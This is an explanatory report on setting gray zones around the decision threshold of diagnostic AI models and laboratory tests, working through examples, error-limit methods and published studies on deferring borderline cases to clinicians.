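# Gray zones around the decision threshold of a diagnostic AI: setting them and deferring borderline cases to clinicians

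## What a gray zone is and why a single cut-off is not enough

A diagnostic AI is software that estimates whether a patient has a disease, usually from an image, a recording such as an electrocardiogram, or a set of measurements. Most of these systems produce a score that is higher when disease is more likely. With a single cut-off, the system classes patients who score at or above it as positive and the rest as negative. A gray zone replaces that cut-off with two, a lower edge and an upper edge. The system rules the disease out below the lower edge (an automatic rule-out) and rules it in above the upper edge (a rule-in). Between the edges it gives no verdict and defers the case to a clinician. The deferral rate is the share of all cases deferred this way.

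A single cut-off can lead to different treatment for patients with nearly the same risk. The ADNEX model estimates, before surgery, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumor is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between an advanced and a conservative operation, and the usual cut-off is a risk of 10%. A woman at 11% then gets the advanced operation and a woman at 9% the conservative one. Yet there are only about two more cancers per 100 women at 11% than at 9%. In *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, Altman and Royston (2006) made the same criticism of cut-offs in medical research generally, that they make people on either side look very different when they are very similar.

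The comparison of the two women also assumes good calibration, meaning that stated risks match observed frequencies. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses as its worked example a test of ADNEX on 894 new patients, in which there were 23% more cancers than the model had predicted. If ADNEX underestimated risk by the same proportion at every level, a stated 9% would mean an actual risk of about 11%, and the woman with the conservative operation would belong on the other side of the cut-off.

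### The basic measures

Of those 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumor. At the 10% cut-off ADNEX gave 578 positive verdicts, 414 of them right and 164 wrong, and 316 negative verdicts, 296 right and 20 wrong. The standard measures all come from these four counts. ("Healthy" here and below means free of the disease in question, so a woman with a benign tumor counts as healthy.)

| Measure | Meaning | ADNEX at a 10% cut-off |
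|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of tested patients who have the disease | 434 of 894 = 49% |
| Sensitivity | share of diseased patients with a positive verdict | 414 of 434 = 95% |
| Specificity | share of healthy patients with a negative verdict | 296 of 460 = 64% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | share of positive verdicts that are right | 414 of 578 = 72% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | share of negative verdicts that are right | 296 of 316 = 94% |
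| Likelihood ratio of a positive verdict | how many times more common it is among diseased than among healthy patients | 95.4% ÷ 35.7% = 2.7 |
| Likelihood ratio of a negative verdict | the same for a negative verdict | 4.6% ÷ 64.3% = 0.07 |

Sensitivity and specificity are conditional on whether the patient has the disease, which nobody knows on the day of the test. The predictive values give the probability that a verdict is right, which is what a patient would ask about, but they depend heavily on prevalence. The odds of disease after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. In a clinic where only 10% of tumors are malignant, the odds beforehand are 1 to 9, and a positive verdict with a likelihood ratio of 2.7 raises the risk to about 23%. The PPV has therefore dropped from 72% to 23%, although the model, cut-off, sensitivity and specificity are the same.

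All of this holds for one cut-off, whereas the ROC curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy patients with a false alarm for every possible cut-off. The AUC is the area under that curve, and it equals the chance that a random diseased patient scores higher than a random healthy one. ADNEX has an AUC of 0.91, so the woman with cancer has the higher score in 91 of 100 such pairs. The AUC does not help to place a cut-off, because it depends only on how patients are ranked. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged but put even a woman at extremely high risk below 10%.

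### Two overlapping curves

The worked examples from here on use an artificial test. Its scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 in healthy patients, mean 2 in diseased patients, and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The scores are on an arbitrary scale and are not probabilities. The AUC is about 0.92, close to that of ADNEX. *Interval of Uncertainty* (Landsheer, 2016) used this pair of distributions among its 27 simulated tests. Real scores seldom follow such simple distributions (diseased patients' scores often vary more than healthy patients' scores), but the arithmetic is easy to follow.

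In this model, the likelihood ratio at a score s is exp(2s − 2). It equals 1 at a score of 1, where the curves cross because that score is equally likely in both groups. Suppose 1,000 patients take the test, 100 of whom have the disease, and the cut-off is 1.

| Score | Diseased | Healthy | Verdict at cut-off 1 | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 7 | 622 | negative | 7 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 9 | 135 | negative | 9 |
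| 1 to 1.5 | 15 | 83 | positive | 83 |
| above 1.5 | 69 | 60 | positive | 60 |

The system makes 159 mistakes on 1,000 patients, missing 16 cases and raising 143 false alarms. Of these mistakes, 92 occur among the 242 patients who score between 0.5 and 1.5, so about a quarter of the patients account for 58% of the mistakes. The system is wrong for 38% of patients in this range, compared with 9% of the others.

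Landsheer (2018), in *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results*, makes the stronger claim that a decision near the crossing point is no better than a coin flip. This is literally true when diseased and healthy patients are equally numerous. But at 10% prevalence, a patient who scores exactly 1 has a 10% risk, the same as before the test, so a positive verdict is wrong nine times in ten and a negative verdict only one time in ten. A score of 1 adds no information at any prevalence.

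Moving a single cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 0.5 the system misses 7 cases and raises 278 false alarms, while at 1.5 it misses 31 and raises 60. A gray zone from 0.5 to 1.5 keeps the lower count of each error, with 7 missed cases and 60 false alarms. The PPV rises from 37% to 53% and the NPV from 97.9% to 98.9%.

The gray zone avoids the 92 mistakes by deferring 242 cases, so its benefit depends on what happens to those cases. If clinicians sorted them no better than the cut-off did, the 92 mistakes would return. This is also the main limit on the argument against a single cut-off. When only two actions are possible, one cut-off is enough, and where to set it depends on how bad each error is. The 10% cut-off for ADNEX, for instance, corresponds to accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each patient with cancer who gets one. A gray zone is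 useful only when there is a third action that is better than guessing and whose benefits justify the added burden.

A gray zone also doesn't prevent nearly identical patients from being treated differently. If its lower edge is 0.50, a patient scoring 0.49 gets a negative result, while one scoring 0.51 gets a closer look. But this is a much smaller difference than one patient getting a negative result and the other a positive one.

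### The early case against yes or no

Doctors were arguing about this long before diagnostic AI. In *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results* (1987), Simel and colleagues objected that researchers either dropped patients whose results were neither positive nor negative from the study or forced them into a cell of the usual four-cell table where they did not belong. They proposed a six-cell table with new definitions of sensitivity and specificity.

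They also distinguished kinds of unclear result that people still confuse, as Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues explain in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*. An uninterpretable result comes from a test that failed, such as a contaminated urine culture. An intermediate result has a likelihood ratio between those of a negative and a positive result. An indeterminate result has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it barely changes the probability of disease. A gray zone is for intermediate and indeterminate results. A blurred scan needs a separate rule because any score it gets may be meaningless.

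Three years later Alvan Feinstein, a leading figure in diagnostic research methods, argued that the positive-negative framework does not represent how clinicians decide (recounted in Shinkins and Perera, *Diagnostic uncertainty*, 2013). In practice, many diagnoses come out as yes, maybe or no. In *A grey zone for quantitative diagnostic and screening tests* (2003), Coste and Pouchot turned this idea into a procedure, with a zone whose width depends partly on how much error the user will tolerate. Two-way results were still the habit in 2016, when Landsheer cited a collection of more than thirty methods for choosing a single cut-off but only a few proposals for three zones.

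### Three reasons for doubt

A clinician can have good reason to doubt the AI's result even when the score is far from the cut-off, so the source of the doubt matters.

Repeating a measurement sometimes gives a different result. *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy including HPV genotyping* reports a direct test of this, using an AI that classifies photographs of the cervix as normal, indeterminate or precancer. The researchers compared the AI's results on two photographs taken at the same visit for each of 920 people. The results agreed for 722 people. For 175 of the other 198, one result was indeterminate and the other was normal or precancer. Only 23 people had one normal result and one precancer result.

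The same is true in the two-curve model. Suppose a repeat test shifts scores by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. A patient who scores 1.05 has a 43% chance of falling below the cut-off of 1 on the repeat test. At 1.5 the chance is about 5%, and at 2 it is below one in a thousand. A range of scores captures this uncertainty well if it is wide compared with the random shifts. Averaging repeated predictions can also make the shifts smaller. *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout* found that sampling a network's predictions repeatedly, with random parts of it switched off each time, made results more repeatable in four medical imaging tasks, especially at the boundaries between classes.

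Overlap is a different problem, in which the measurement is fine but diseased and healthy patients share the same score. Repeating the test should give the same unhelpful result, apart from random error. More training data may not help either, according to Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, because the data the model receives may lack the information that would distinguish the two groups. Gray zones are designed for overlap. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) notes that such cases commonly lie close to the decision boundary.

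A patient may also be unlike those the model learned from, because of a rare condition, a faulty sensor or a change in who comes to the clinic. The model can give such a patient a very low or very high score with no basis for it, so a gray zone defined by a range of scores will catch the case only by chance. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues, 2026) argues that classifiers' probabilities can approximate the uncertainty caused by overlap between classes, but do not show when a case lies outside the training experience.

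Their own experiment suggests how much a second signal might add. They trained a classifier on 137,593 chest X-rays and tested how well the distance between each score and the cut-off of 0.5 identified its errors. The AUC was 0.74, and it rose to 0.77 when they added a measure of how much the prediction varied across 30 randomized runs. The gain is modest, but all the images came from a single institution, where unusual patients are presumably scarce, so it is weak evidence of how much the second signal would add at a hospital that supplied no training data.

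The model's lack of knowledge can affect ordinary patients as well. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 ovarian cancer models for each of several training-set sizes, varying the method, the handling of measurements, the hospital that supplied the data and the random sample of patients. They then applied every model to the same 100 women. With 10,000 synthetic training patients per model, the average AUC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but the middle 95% of a woman's risk estimates spanned 0.39 on average and 0.99 in the worst case. At a 10% cut-off, an average of 11% of the models gave a different decision from the majority. A gray zone around one model's cut-off therefore contains the patients who are borderline for that model, but some women who test negative under it would be borderline or positive under another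 equally good model.

### What deferral can mean

Deferring a case to a clinician can mean at least three things. The clinician may read the case without seeing the AI's output, read it with the AI's score visible, or order another test and decide based on the result. In the 2018 paper, Landsheer adds two more options, repeating the same test and waiting to see how the disease develops.

How to handle a borderline case depends on the reason for doubt. If the measurement varies when repeated, it makes sense to take it again. If patients with and without the disease have overlapping scores, the case needs new information. A clinician who looks at the same image as the AI may not have any, unless they notice something the model misses or the patient's history helps. If the patient is unlike those in the training data, the score is less trustworthy than anything else in the file, so there is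 reason to read the case without it. *Before the Clinic* (2025), a paper on design principles for healthcare AI, makes a similar distinction between ambiguous cases, which need additional evaluation, and cases at the limits of the model's knowledge, on which it should abstain.

Fanshawe and Vazquez-Montes warn in *How to reduce diagnostic error* that further tests can also raise the total cost of diagnosis if many patients fall in the middle zone. In the example above, testing every deferred patient again would take 242 tests. Only 24 of those patients, about 10%, have the disease. The prevalence among all 1,000 patients is the same, so the score does not concentrate the disease in the group that clinicians receive.

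## Gray zones set by a fixed interval or by expert judgment

The easiest way to set a gray zone is to add a margin on each side of an existing cut-off. A system that outputs probabilities, with a cut-off of 0.5, might defer every case from 0.45 to 0.55. *Thyroid nodule and lymph node metastasis assessment from ultrasound images* describes an AI that flags ambiguous cases for special attention, and gives 0.4 to 0.6 as an example range. Some laboratories instead set the margin as a percentage of the cut-off. Such rules are easy to explain and program, but the width alone doesn't show how many patients will fall in the zone or how many errors will remain outside it.

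The two-curve model shows how much a gray zone's effect depends on where the interval lies. The table gives three gray zones of the same width, each centered on a different cut-off, for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease.

| Cut-off | Gray zone | Deferred | Diseased patients among them | Mistakes the cut-off alone would make there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 351 | 6 | 174 |
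| 1 (crossing point) | 0.5 to 1.5 | 242 | 24 | 92 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 93 | 38 | 34 |

The deferral rate falls from 35% to 9% because most of these patients are healthy and healthy patients score around 0. If half the patients had the disease, the zone at the crossing point would defer 242 patients and each of the others would defer 222. More diseased patients are also missed as the zone moves up. Fewer than 1 of the 100 score below the lower edge of the first zone, compared with 7 for the second and 31 for the third.

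### The same interval on different scores

A range of predicted probabilities, such as 0.45 to 0.55, means the same thing for different models only if they are equally well calibrated. Suppose four models all use the test score from the example and rank patients identically, but convert the score into a probability differently.

| How the model states risk | Test scores between 0.45 and 0.55 | Deferred per 1,000 | Actual risk of deferred patients | Diseased patients ruled out, of 100 |
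|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately | 2.00 to 2.20 | 16 | 45% to 55% | 50 |
| Too extreme (actual odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1) | 2.05 to 2.15 | 8 | 47% to 53% | 52 |
| Too cautious (actual odds of 4 to 1 become 2 to 1) | 1.90 to 2.30 | 32 | 40% to 60% | 46 |
| As if half of all patients had the disease | 0.90 to 1.10 | 49 | 8% to 12% | 14 |

The last row could arise if a developer trained the model on equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients and a clinic then used it where only 10% have the disease. In the first row, the probabilities are perfect, but the system still rules out half of the diseased patients because a cut-off of 0.5 is far too high for most diseases that a doctor wants to find. A margin of 0.05 does almost nothing to correct this.

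Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Index*, applied a gray zone of 0.4 to 0.6 to three real models that predicted from mass spectra whether a bacterium, *Enterococcus faecium*, was resistant to the antibiotic vancomycin. The models' accuracy was nearly equal at 76% to 78%. With the gray zone, the deep-learning model withheld 262 results, a second model 421 and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) 1,141. If these counts refer to the external test set of 2,280 samples, as seems likely, the deferral rates were 11%, 18% and 50%. Accuracy on the remaining samples rose to 82%, 82% and 88%. The random forest became the most accurate only by withholding far more results than the other two. Wang and colleagues chose the interval as an illustration. They propose a measure of how lopsided the score distributions are to predict which models suit a gray zone, but for a single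 model it is simpler to count the cases inside the proposed zone.

Converting the scores to probabilities first removes part of the problem. Rothaus, Grün and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD*, studied a product that reads retinal scans of patients with wet macular degeneration and recommends either an injection into the eye or waiting. The researchers wanted to defer cases with a 20% to 80% probability of injection, which corresponded to scores of 33 to 64 on the product's scale of 0 to 100. Reading the scores as percentages would have set the limits at 20 and 80, making the zone almost twice as wide.

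The zone deferred 89 of 412 examinations, and accuracy was 92.3% on the rest, compared with 88.6% on all 412. By the counts in the study's table, 22 of the 47 mistakes fell inside the zone. Of the 25 outside it, 20 were eyes that needed an injection but scored too low. The researchers attribute many such misses to small pockets of fluid that the AI underestimated. A moderately wider zone would not catch the ones with very low scores. The researchers set the zone's edges using the same examinations they tested it on, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

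### Three laboratory tests

Laboratories have used gray zones for much longer than AI developers have. Detect-TB, a Brazilian test for tuberculosis DNA in sputum, produces a color reaction that a machine measures. *Performance of a molecular assay to detect Mycobacterium tuberculosis complex DNA* (Verza, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) used a cut-off of 0.250 and a gray zone from there to 0.275, 10% above the cut-off. The zone lies only above the cut-off, so a weak positive is checked again, but a reading just below it, such as 0.249, is treated as negative.

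Only 3 of 302 samples fell in the zone. The laboratories retested all three, the results were still inconclusive, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. Among the other 299 samples, the test missed 10 of the 65 cases that microscopy or culture had confirmed and gave 16 false positives. Verza and colleagues suggest contamination during handling as a cause of the false positives at one site, and sputum with few bacteria as a cause of missed cases at another. Neither problem necessarily produces a reading near the cut-off, so a narrow zone was unlikely to prevent these errors.

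The urea breath test detects *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium that raises the risk of gastric cancer. The patient swallows urea containing a heavy form of carbon, which the bacterium releases into the breath as carbon dioxide. Li, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Cut-off optimization for 13C-urea breath test in a community-based trial*, defined the gray zone as a rise of 2.5 to 4.0 units over baseline, the same range that recommended cut-offs span. The best cut-off in their own population was 3.8, so the zone extended 1.3 units below it but only 0.2 above.

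They then gave an antibody test to 2,113 people in the zone, and 69.5% were positive. Even among those below 3.8, who would have been classed as uninfected on the breath test alone, 65.5% were positive, and within this group the rate did not vary detectably with the breath result. If people just above 2.5 are positive about as often as people at 3.7, there is little reason to think the uncertainty ends at 2.5. Li and colleagues therefore say that the interval needs further study. The antibody test overstates current infection, since antibodies can persist for years after treatment. But in a separate group of 300 people, it was positive in only 27% of those with a negative breath test, so the lower edge still looks too high.

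EsoGuard differs from both because its maker calculated a gray zone from data and then decided against using it. The test looks for Barrett's esophagus, a precursor of esophageal cancer, by measuring chemical marks called methylation on two genes, *VIM* and *CCNA1*. A result is positive above 1% for *VIM* or 0.5% for *CCNA1*. In *Analytical Validation of a DNA Methylation Biomarker Test*, Ghosal, Verma and colleagues (2024) calculated gray zones of 0.58% to 1.95% for *VIM* and 0.24% to 1.57% for *CCNA1* from samples with known endoscopy results and artificial samples near the cut-off.

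The company justifies reporting only positive or negative results by citing the 1.7% of 2,617 routine samples that were in the gray zone for both genes. But another 12.2% were apparently in the zone for *VIM* alone and 1.3% for *CCNA1* alone, so about 15% were borderline on at least one gene. In a separate set of 93 samples with endoscopy results, 30 were borderline on at least one gene. Of those 30 test results, 57% were correct, 40% were false positives and 3% were false negatives. These 93 samples are probably the ones from the company's own clinical study, in which the test made 17 errors. If so, 13 of the 17 errors were in borderline samples.

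The company argues more convincingly that a gray zone would change only the label for samples just above the cut-off, because doctors would order endoscopy for an indeterminate result as they do for a positive one. A gray zone could still change care for patients just below the cut-off, who now get no endoscopy, but false negatives were rare in this sample.

### Margins based on repeatability

A margin is justified when a second measurement of the same patient would often fall on the other side of the cut-off. The size of this random variation then determines the margin's width. The random shifts assumed earlier for the two-curve model have a standard deviation of 0.3, so a score must be at least 1.645 × 0.3 = 0.49 away from the cut-off to keep the chance of crossing it below 5%. This gives a gray zone of 0.51 to 1.49, nearly the same as the one used so far.

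If the standard deviation were 0.1, the same rule would give a zone of 0.84 to 1.16 and defer only 80 patients. But 122 of the 159 mistakes made with the single cut-off would fall outside the zone, because they come from the overlap between the two groups rather than from random variation.

*Effects of Sample Deposition Medium and Drying on Spectroscopic Quantification* applies similar reasoning to a model that estimates a ratio of two lipids. Doctors use this ratio to assess the risk of respiratory distress syndrome, commonly with a cut-off of 2.2. The gray zone consists of all predictions whose 95% prediction interval includes 2.2. The average uncertainty is ±0.23, so the zone runs from 1.97 to 2.43. It covers errors in estimating the ratio but does not account for how well the ratio itself separates sick infants from healthy ones.

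Repeatability studies need samples near the cut-off, but these are easy to leave out. Ghosal and colleagues tested ten samples at least three times each, and each sample got the same result every time. However, the positive samples averaged 2.4% or more for *VIM* and the negative ones about 0%, so none fell in that gene's gray zone. When the laboratory changed its procedure to measure both genes in one tube, 3 of 77 samples changed from positive to negative. Their *VIM* values were 1.1%, 1.1% and 1.2%.

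Most AI systems return the same score when run twice on the same file, so testing repeatability requires a new image of the same patient, as with the paired cervical photographs in Zambia. Published data of this kind seem to be scarce for diagnostic AI. It is easier to shift, rotate or brighten an existing image slightly and measure how far the score moves, but this covers only the changes that somebody thought to try. Scanning patients on a second machine is more informative, but the difference in scores may be systematic. If one scanner raises every score by 0.05, a wider gray zone hides the problem, and it would be better to correct the scores or set separate edges for each machine.

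### Ranges chosen by clinicians

Instead of adding a margin to a cut-off, a developer can ask clinicians which cases they would want to see. Clinicians can state the risk below which they would send a patient home without further tests and the risk above which they would treat without them, but they can hardly judge whether a score of 0.37 from an unfamiliar model is borderline. The developer therefore has to convert the two risks into scores, which again requires good calibration. The variation between answers also matters, because if half the panel would accept a 1% risk of missed cancer and the other half 5%, an edge at 3% would match neither group's answer.

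It is hard to find diagnostic AI studies from 2025 and 2026 in which a panel of clinicians chose the gray zone itself, so there is little evidence on how far clinicians would agree. In the nearest example, *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (February 2026), clinicians limit errors by setting the lowest acceptable PPV and NPV, for instance 95% and 99%, and the scores at the edges of the zone are calculated from the data rather than chosen by judgment.

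A related method is to have several clinicians read the same cases and put the gray zone where they disagree. This is attractive when expert opinion is the best available standard, because a "correct" verdict means little if the experts are split. But in *Beyond Blur* (2026), on an AI that judges whether skin photographs are good enough for remote diagnosis, clinicians disagreed on borderline photographs partly because they were weighing information about the patient that the model did not have. A range of image scores could therefore reflect their disagreement only roughly. Clinicians can also agree on a case that the AI gets wrong, so where a biopsy or follow-up can settle the diagnosis, the AI's actual errors are a better guide to the gray zone's edges than disagreement among clinicians.

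### The coronary pressure zone

Clinical convention can also fix a range, as in a well-studied example from cardiology. When a coronary artery is narrowed, a cardiologist can pass a wire through the narrowing and compare the pressure beyond it with the pressure before it. The established index, fractional flow reserve (FFR), requires a drug that widens the small vessels, usually adenosine. An FFR of 0.80 or less means the narrowing restricts blood flow enough to consider treatment. The instantaneous wave-free ratio (iFR) is a similar index measured at rest, without the drug. For both indices, lower values mean more severe disease, the reverse of the AI scores in this report.

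The convention has three parts:

- at an iFR of 0.85 or below, treat the narrowing
- between 0.85 and 0.94, give the drug and decide by FFR
- at 0.94 or above, leave the narrowing untreated (cardiologists call this "deferring" treatment, which has nothing to do with deferral to a clinician).

These edges came from data, but the level of agreement they were meant to achieve was a matter of judgment. Petraco, Park and colleagues (2013), in *Hybrid iFR-FFR decision-making strategy*, compared the two indices in 577 narrowings and looked for iFR values with predictive values above 90% in each direction. They considered 95% overall agreement with FFR ideal, which meant giving the drug in 43% of cases. A 90% target would have required it in 26% of cases, and a 99% target in 69%.

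The 95% overstates how well iFR alone agrees with FFR. It includes the cases inside the zone, which agree automatically because FFR is used to classify them. If 5% of all cases disagree and only 57% lie outside the zone, iFR misclassifies about 9% of the cases outside it. The deferral rate depends on the patients. In another group, with more severe disease and fewer intermediate narrowings, only 23% needed the second test with the same edges, and agreement was 96%.

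Escaned, Echavarría-Pinto and colleagues (2015), in *Prospective Assessment of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Instantaneous Wave-Free Ratio*, tested the zone in new patients at 45 centers, with the edges fixed in advance. They analyzed 690 narrowings after excluding a quarter of the recordings for quality reasons. A single cut-off of 0.89 classified 82.5% correctly. Outside the gray zone, iFR was right in 91.6% of cases, and using FFR for the 31% inside it brought overall accuracy to 94.2%. These figures imply that the single cut-off was wrong for about 38% of cases inside the zone, compared with 8% outside. The company that makes the measuring equipment funded the study, but an independent laboratory did the analysis.

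Escaned and colleagues also calculated how wide the zone would have to be for a given accuracy outside it. For at least 90%, the conventional zone was about right, with treatment at an iFR of 0.86 or below and no treatment at 0.94 or above. For 95%, the lower limit would drop to 0.78 while the upper limit would rise only to 0.95, a difference that a symmetrical margin around 0.89 would have missed.

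However, it is unclear whether better agreement with FFR benefits patients. FFR has its own gray zone, from 0.75 to 0.80, and most of the disagreements in the study fell there. Shuttleworth, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Instantaneous Wave-Free Ratio–Fractional Flow Reserve versus Fractional Flow Reserve*, found that measuring FFR when iFR fell in its gray zone raised agreement from 84% to 94% in 50 narrowings at a Scottish hospital. But they also point to DEFINE-FLAIR, a trial with about 2,500 patients, in which treatment guided by iFR alone was not inferior to treatment guided by FFR.

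### Checking the edges afterwards

A hospital can adopt a fixed or conventional range without a large dataset, and staff can remember it. Clinicians may also accept limits they helped to choose more readily than limits from a calculation they cannot follow. However, such a range comes without an error rate, so clinicians cannot tell from "0.45 to 0.55" how often a rule-out will be wrong.

Counting the patients with the disease in each band shows how much risk remains after a rule-out. *A multivariable probability score integrating routine immunoassay results* uses a model for antisynthetase syndrome, a rare autoimmune disease, and divides its probabilities at 25% and 70%. The lower figure is close to a statistically optimal cut-off of 22.5%, and the wider bands are meant to make interpretation easier. The disease was present in 5 of 85 patients below the lower edge, 4 of 15 between the edges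 and 24 of 25 above the upper one. Ruling out everyone below the lower edge would therefore have missed 5 of the 33 patients with the disease, and the risk among those ruled out was about 6%. Whether that is acceptable is a medical question.

The risk estimates are still imprecise. With 5 cases in 85, the true risk below the lower edge could plausibly be between 2% and 13%, and with 4 in 15, the risk inside the zone could be between 8% and 55%. A check is also much less useful if someone adjusts the edges after seeing the results. Biswas, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, uses the iFR zone as an example in *Diagnostic devices with intermediate/gray zone output* and says that developers need to fix both edges before the validation study. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) adds that the validation should use outside data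 and report subgroups separately before the threshold for accepting an AI's output is frozen. Subgroups matter particularly for a fixed interval, because if scores are lower in one group of patients, the same edges will rule out more of its diseased members.

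## Gray zones set by limits on misclassification

A hospital can first decide how many errors it will tolerate, then calculate the edges of the gray zone from the AI's scores for patients whose diagnosis it already knows. The same scores can give very different gray zones depending on how the limit is worded. "At most 5% of diseased patients may get a negative verdict" requires a sensitivity of at least 95%, while "at most 5% of negative verdicts may be wrong" requires an NPV of at least 95%.

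### Limits on sensitivity and specificity

The simplest method is the two-graph ROC, which Greiner proposed in 1995. Laboratories use it mainly for ELISA tests, which detect substances such as antibodies in a sample. The user plots sensitivity and specificity against every cut-off. As the cut-off rises, sensitivity falls and specificity rises. The lower edge of the gray zone is the cut-off where sensitivity is 95%, and the upper edge is the cut-off where specificity is 95%. A looser version uses 90% for both.

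High sensitivity determines the lower edge of the gray zone, below which the verdict is negative. If 95% of diseased patients score above that edge, only 5% score below it, so ruling out disease in everyone below it misses few diseased patients. This use of sensitivity may seem odd because high sensitivity is good for finding disease, and *TG.ROC*, the manual page of a program for this method, includes a warning about it.

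In the two-curve example, with means of 2 and 0, the lower edge is 2 − 1.645 = 0.355 and the upper edge is 1.645. Each group has 31% of its patients between the edges. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 of them diseased, the system defers 311, rules out 580 (5 of them wrongly) and rules in 109 (45 wrongly).

The deferral rate depends on how well the test separates the groups. The same limits would defer 69% of patients if the two means were only 1 apart (an AUC of 0.76), but only 4% if they were 3 apart (an AUC of 0.98). Beyond a distance of 3.29, the edges cross and there is no gray zone. For such strong tests, Greiner advised using a single cut-off.

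Gray zones can be very wide in practice. In *Availability and threshold of the vasoactive-inotropic score for predicting early extubation*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) applied 5% misclassification limits to a score that adds up the doses of drugs supporting a patient's heart and circulation. They used the score to predict which patients would still need a breathing tube eight hours after heart valve surgery. The AUC was a respectable 0.864, but the gray zone, from 12 to 17.2, contained 187 of 379 patients (49.3%).

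The low scores outside that zone weren't reliable either. In the study's table, 27 patients scored below the zone, and 12 of them (44%) needed the tube for longer than eight hours. That error rate is compatible with a 5% limit because the limit applies to the 267 patients who kept the tube that long, and 12 of 267 is 4.5%. Above the zone, the prediction was right for 162 of 165 patients. Most patients in this study kept the tube longer than eight hours, so high scores were more likely to be right than low ones.

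Shinkins's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Evaluation and Expansion of Methodologies Relating to the Reporting and Analyses*, applied 90% limits to three blood tests for serious bacterial infection in children. The gray zones contained between 55% and 64% of the children. These limits place 10% of the infected children in the negative category and 10% of the uninfected children in the positive category. The thesis incorrectly describes them as misclassifying, by definition, 10% of the children in the negative and positive categories. For C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, 193 of the 259 children tested had an intermediate or serious infection. About 25 children fell below the lower limit, and about 19 of them (10% of 193) were infected. Roughly three quarters of the children with a negative result were therefore infected, the same proportion as among all the children tested.

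### Why 95% becomes 93%

Greiner and colleagues stated that the method guarantees a sensitivity and specificity of at least 95% when users consider only the results outside the zone. It doesn't, as Landsheer showed in 2016. In the two-curve example, 5 of the 100 diseased patients get a negative verdict, but only 69 get any verdict, because the system defers the other 31. The sensitivity among patients with a verdict is therefore 64 of 69, or 93%. In general,

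sensitivity among patients with a verdict = 1 − (share of diseased patients ruled out) ÷ (1 − share of diseased patients deferred).

The same formula gives the specificity if healthy patients replace diseased ones and false alarms replace missed cases. The shortfall grows as the zone gets larger. In Landsheer's clinical example, a model predicted whether the tumor had broken through the capsule around the prostate in 380 men with prostate cancer. With 95% limits, the zone contained 200 men, and sensitivity and specificity were both 89% among the other 180.

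Whether the lower figure matters depends on what happens to the deferred patients. If clinicians diagnose all of them correctly, the hospital as a whole misses 5 of every 100 diseased patients, which matches the limit. But a developer who reports accuracy only for the cases the AI decided should report 93%.

### From acceptable risk to likelihood ratios

Coste and Pouchot's method, from *A grey zone for quantitative diagnostic and screening tests*, limits the predictive values instead. The user estimates the prevalence, then states the highest acceptable risk of disease after a rule-out and the lowest acceptable risk after a rule-in. These are 1 − NPV and PPV. Dividing the required odds by the odds before the test gives the likelihood ratios that the test has to reach:

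- for a rule-in, at least [PPV ÷ (1 − PPV)] ÷ [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)]
- for a rule-out, at most [(1 − NPV) ÷ NPV] ÷ [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)].

The last step is to calculate both likelihood ratios at every possible cut-off. For scores above the cut-off, the ratio is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), and for scores below it, the ratio is (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity. The upper edge is the lowest cut-off that meets the rule-in requirement, and the lower edge is the highest cut-off that meets the rule-out requirement.

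Coste and Pouchot's own example, which Landsheer reworked in 2018, is iron deficiency in children. The test measures the hemoglobin in young red blood cells, and low values suggest deficiency. Coste and Pouchot took the prevalence as 10%, so the odds before the test are 1 to 9. Missing a deficient child can have serious consequences, so they allowed a risk of only 0.1% after a rule-out. Treating a healthy child does little harm, so 70% was enough for a rule-in. The required likelihood ratios are

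- for a rule-in, (0.7 ÷ 0.3) × 9 = 21
- for a rule-out, (0.001 ÷ 0.999) × 9 = 0.009.

No single cut-off on this test, which has an AUC of 0.78, comes close to achieving both a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 95%. The gray zone runs from 23 to 28 and contains 185 of the 210 children (88%), compared with 72% for the two-graph ROC at 95%. Because only 43 of the children were deficient, missing even one would lower the sensitivity to 98%, so the 99% requirement means missing none.

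Limits of this kind do hold among the patients who receive a verdict, at least in the data used to set the zone's edges. Ozturk, Esenboga and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement of Uncertainty in Prediction of No-Reflow Phenomenon*, studied 510 patients after doctors had reopened a blocked heart artery. In 110 of them, blood still flowed poorly, a complication called no-reflow. The researchers tried to predict it from blood counts and required a PPV of 60% and an NPV of 95%, which meant likelihood ratios of 5.45 and 0.19. The gray zone contained 220 patients. For the other 290, the published accuracy figures imply 107 positive verdicts, of which 61% were correct, and 183 negative verdicts, of which 95% were correct.

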